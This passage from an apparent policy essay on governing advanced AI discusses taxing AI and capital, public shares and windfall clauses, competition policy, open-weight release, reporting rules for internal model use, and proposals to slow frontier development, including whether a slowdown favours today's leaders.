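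Until then, they would mostly avoid taxing chips and robots, because such taxes discourage useful investment. They would tax the AI services that consumers buy and exempt those that businesses use. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) is more favourable to taxing AI directly. In its model, the tax becomes worthwhile once AI makes office workers consider switching to manual jobs, which could happen soon.

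Economists generally like taxes on rent, which is income beyond what a company needs to justify an investment, because the company would make the same investment without it. One method is a cash-flow tax. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training, and its investors need $110 million back a year later. With a 50 percent tax, the government refunds half the cost and takes half the revenue. If revenue is $110 million, investors put in $50 million and get back $55 million, so they still earn 10 percent. If revenue is $300 million, the government collects $150 million. But the government also has to pay half the cost of every training run that fails, and a high profit may be a reward for risk instead of rent.

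Capital can move abroad, which limits all of these policies. If investors can earn 10 percent after tax in other countries, an investment in a country that taxes returns at 20 percent has to earn 12.5 percent before tax to match that. Companies invest elsewhere until capital at home is scarce enough to earn that much. If workers still need capital to be productive, this scarcity lowers their wages, so they pay part of a tax on owners. AI companies can move easily because a data centre can serve customers in another country.

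| What a country taxes | How to avoid the tax |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Build the next ones abroad |
| A developer's profits | Record the profits in a country with lower taxes |
| Residents' shares | Move to another country |
| AI services that residents buy | Difficult, because the customers stay |
| Land | Impossible, because it can't move |

A country without a frontier developer can still tax the AI its residents use, though residents may pay much of the tax through higher prices. Countries need to cooperate to tax profits effectively. More than 130 of them agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinationals. But in January 2026 they exempted groups with American parent companies from the tax's main international rules, and most leading AI developers are American.

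Taxes on compute, AI services and robots are still mostly proposals. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes the objection that robot taxes are hard to define, administer and justify. Consumption taxes would be easier to use because most countries already have them, although the United States has no national sales tax.

### Public shares and promised profits

A government could also own part of AI companies. Under an equity tax, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* attributes to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, a company gives the public newly issued shares instead of cash. Existing owners then hold a smaller part of the company.

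Five percent of Anthropic would be worth about $67 billion at the price of its public offering, or roughly $200 for each American, which wouldn't replace anyone's wages today. If the company became 100 times as valuable, the same stake would be worth about $20,000 per person. Korinek and Lockwood regard public shares as insurance because they would gain value if AI replaced most workers and tax revenue from wages disappeared. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares would earn little, but the government could still tax wages.

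Investors may fear that a government that takes 5 percent once will do so again. The government could instead buy shares at the market price. But that price already includes the profits investors expect, so the public would gain much only if AI proved more profitable than expected. Buying shares is also the main option for countries with no large AI company to tax.

Shares that pay dividends don't necessarily give the public control, as Anthropic's share structure shows. Voting shares would give the government a say in a company's decisions, but also a financial reason to regulate that company leniently.

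A fund could also make citizens more dependent on the state, as in the oil states described in the last section. *Universal basic capital* avoids part of this problem by giving the shares to individuals, who then don't rely on each new government for their income. But people short of money might sell early and miss most of the gains, unless the law stopped them.

Companies can also promise to share very large profits, an arrangement called a windfall clause. For example, a developer might promise half of any annual profit above $1 trillion. If it earned $1.5 trillion, it would give away $250 billion. The promise is easy to make because it costs nothing now, but a company that rich might be powerful enough to break it, or could spend the money on chips so that the profit never appeared. A gift of shares is harder to avoid. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund already owns about 5 percent of the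 company, and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation held about 26 percent of OpenAI after its 2025 restructuring. In both cases, the public depends on people it didn't elect to spend the money well.

### Steering AI towards helping workers

Governments could try to raise the demand for workers instead of compensating them afterwards. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) study how taxes and subsidies could favour some inventions over others. They say an invention is better for workers if it complements their labour, if the workers it affects have relatively low incomes, and if labour accounts for a large share of the cost of the goods involved. A tool that helps care workers look after more patients would do well on all three, unless it just let employers hire fewer care workers.

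The argument for steering technology is strongest where the social safety net works badly. If a government loses much of each dollar it redistributes, it may do better to accept slightly less efficient technology that keeps wages higher.

A government rarely knows in advance which inventions will help workers, though. The same coding model can assist one programmer and replace another. As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering innovation rise up to a point and then fall, and redistribution becomes more useful. Recursive self-improvement could bring that point closer, perhaps before a new tax has changed what companies invent.

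### Competition

Competition policy can reduce rents before anyone has to tax them. Regulators can block a merger that would weaken competition, but large technology companies often invest in AI developers without taking them over. Amazon and Google, for example, together own about 28 percent of Anthropic but can't elect any of its directors. In March 2025, Britain's competition regulator decided it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger because Microsoft, despite its strong influence over OpenAI, had not taken control of it.

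Wider merger rules could cover such partnerships. The objection is that developers need the money and chips, and that without them Google might face fewer serious rivals. A regulator could meet this objection by allowing the investment but banning exclusive terms. If only one cloud company can sell a popular model, customers who want that model have to use that company's cloud. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, while several clouds now sell Anthropic's models.

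Exclusive access to supplies such as SK hynix's memory may matter more now. A rule that reserved some capacity for smaller buyers would help new developers, but it could limit the long contracts that give suppliers the confidence to build factories.

None of these rules would stop a developer from pulling ahead through its own research. Regulators can block Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face more easily than they can prevent a company from using its best model to build a better one.

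Governments can also give researchers compute, as the United States began to do with a pilot programme in January 2024. Renting 10,000 H100 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $175 million a year, less than half a percent of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure. A public cluster of this size couldn't support a new frontier developer, but universities could use it to test models and look for methods that need little compute.

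Open-weight models spread power further, because anyone with enough chips can run them and no company can take them back. For the same reason, releasing them can conflict with safety. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within weeks, and that fixing them now takes longer than finding them. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models in cyber skills by about half a year, so attackers could have a free model with similar skills before companies have fixed all the flaws.

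The problem may be worse in biology. As Chan and colleagues point out, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

Open weights can also conflict with national security, because rival states can download them. A government that encourages open weights while restricting chip exports gives its rivals models even as it limits their access to the hardware.

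One compromise is to delay the public release of dangerous abilities while vetted defenders use them. This protects the public better, but the developer or the government decides who counts as a defender. Openness is easier to justify for ordinary business uses, where wide access lowers prices and adds little danger. As of December 2026, developers still mostly choose for themselves whether to publish their models' weights, though three bills in the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models.

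### Reporting on research inside companies

Regulators can't judge whether one developer is pulling ahead of its competitors if they don't know what its internal models can do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what existing laws require when a company uses a model only for its own work.

| Law | What companies must report about internal use | What it misses |
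|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, and safety incidents within 15 days | It doesn't define "extensive" internal use or require developers to register |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar summaries, and safety incidents within 72 hours | It has the same undefined term, applies only to models with a link to New York, and doesn't protect whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A general description of safety procedures, and serious incidents | Detailed reports are due only when a company puts a model on the market |

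The American laws apply these duties to large developers, and New York also makes them register. But neither state receives the test results behind the summaries, so officials can't check whether the summaries are accurate.

The laws also leave companies to decide when a model has changed enough to matter. A developer might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on internal code and connecting it to new tools. If the developer considers each change minor, it doesn't have to report any of them separately, even if the model can do far more by March. These rules suit a product with occasional new versions much better than an internal research system that changes every day.

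These laws mainly address catastrophic risk, so they wouldn't necessarily reveal a growing economic lead. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. The spending breakdown would supply the term missing from Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how strong the loop is.

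The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework depends on measures of recursive self-improvement that don't exist yet. This is a good reason not to base a legal limit on one number, but it's a weaker argument against collecting spending figures that companies already have. Companies also worry about revealing secrets to rivals. Confidential reports would reduce that risk, but customers, investors and the public would learn little from them.

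The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would let federal evaluators ask for some of this information, including estimates of how much work AI does without human review (Office of Rep. Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Evaluators would request it through the government's testing agreements with companies, so a company without an agreement might not be covered.

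The July version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have required large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). Anthropic takes in about $186 million a day at its third-quarter rate, so the maximum daily fine for one violation would be about half a percent of its daily revenue.

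Evaluators also need enough money to make sense of the reports. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends giving CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, a budget of at least $84 million a year, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a day.

### Proposals to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Quartz (2026). Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Scientific American reported that Anthropic loosely modeled its proposal on the treaties that limited nuclear missiles. The leading developers would all have to take part and be able to prove that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think the call was genuine.

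More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Clark published in full. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. They argue that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind quickly agreed. Amodei expected progress to seem fast even at the slower pace. Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pausing to braking a car that is going 65 miles an hour, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that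 would take it to 10,000.

An informal agreement would be fragile, because the first company to break it could gain the most. A formal agreement between companies might break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so governments would probably have to authorise or impose it.

Chan and colleagues suggest that a government could limit how much AI capabilities increase in a given period, require better safety measures before a company expands its automated research, or prepare to pause particular research jobs in data centres. They also want governments to fund ways of checking whether other countries comply.

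The draft SAFE AI Act includes some of these ideas. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. The bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit the growth of capabilities or of the inputs to development. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation.

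### Would a slowdown protect today's leaders?

The leaders of the largest AI companies have an interest in rules that keep others behind them. A slowdown could do this, depending on who has to slow down.

Suppose a leader stays four months ahead of a follower unless a rule changes the gap, and both improve by one point a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| What happens | Leader's advantage after eight months |
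|---|---|
| Both continue at today's pace | 4 points |
| Both become ten times faster | 40 points |
| A rule halves both companies' pace | 4 points |
| A rule halves only the leader's pace | None |

If AI progress would otherwise continue at today's pace, an equal limit protects the leader. The gap stays at 4 points, but the follower needs eight months to close it instead of four, and the leader can charge high prices for longer before a rival matches its model. If there would otherwise be an intelligence explosion, the same limit prevents a much larger gap. The criticism that a slowdown helps the leaders is therefore strongest if AI progress wouldn't have accelerated much without it.

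A limit on how capable any company's AI may become would be better for competition, since followers could keep improving until they reached the limit. A limit on compute could harm competition if it let each company keep the compute it already had. Expensive safety tests also favour large companies. A $100 million test would equal about 0.25 percent of Anthropic's annual spending on compute and infrastructure, but 10 percent for a company that spends $1 billion.

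A rule that restricted only what companies release would harm competition most, because the leader could keep improving its private models while rivals had nothing new to copy. A slowdown would help followers only if it covered internal research, where existing laws are weakest.

Governments could also abuse their power over the pace of AI development. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law might let a government slow every company except a favourite. Published criteria, and courts that can overturn a decision, would make this harder.

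The argument that a slowdown gives institutions time to catch up is stronger when applied to lawmaking than to workers' job prospects. Political institutions move slowly, as Amodei notes, but a two-year delay could be enough to pass a tax law or set up a national fund. Workers would benefit less. If AI took over half the work in an occupation in four years instead of two, and demand didn't grow, the share of workers who retired in that time would rise only from 5 percent to 10 percent, and another 40 percent would still need new jobs.

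Followers also include foreign rivals. If American developers slowed from one point a month to half a point while Chinese developers kept improving by one point a month, a 4-point American lead would disappear in eight months. People who worry about a few American companies holding too much power might welcome that, but the US government probably wouldn't, so an American slowdown is unlikely to last without an agreement that includes China.

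Britain plans to seek a broader international agreement, the Manchester Compact, when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Disclosure and independent checks could help countries verify a slowdown, but the compact's stated aims don't include limiting the pace of AI progress.
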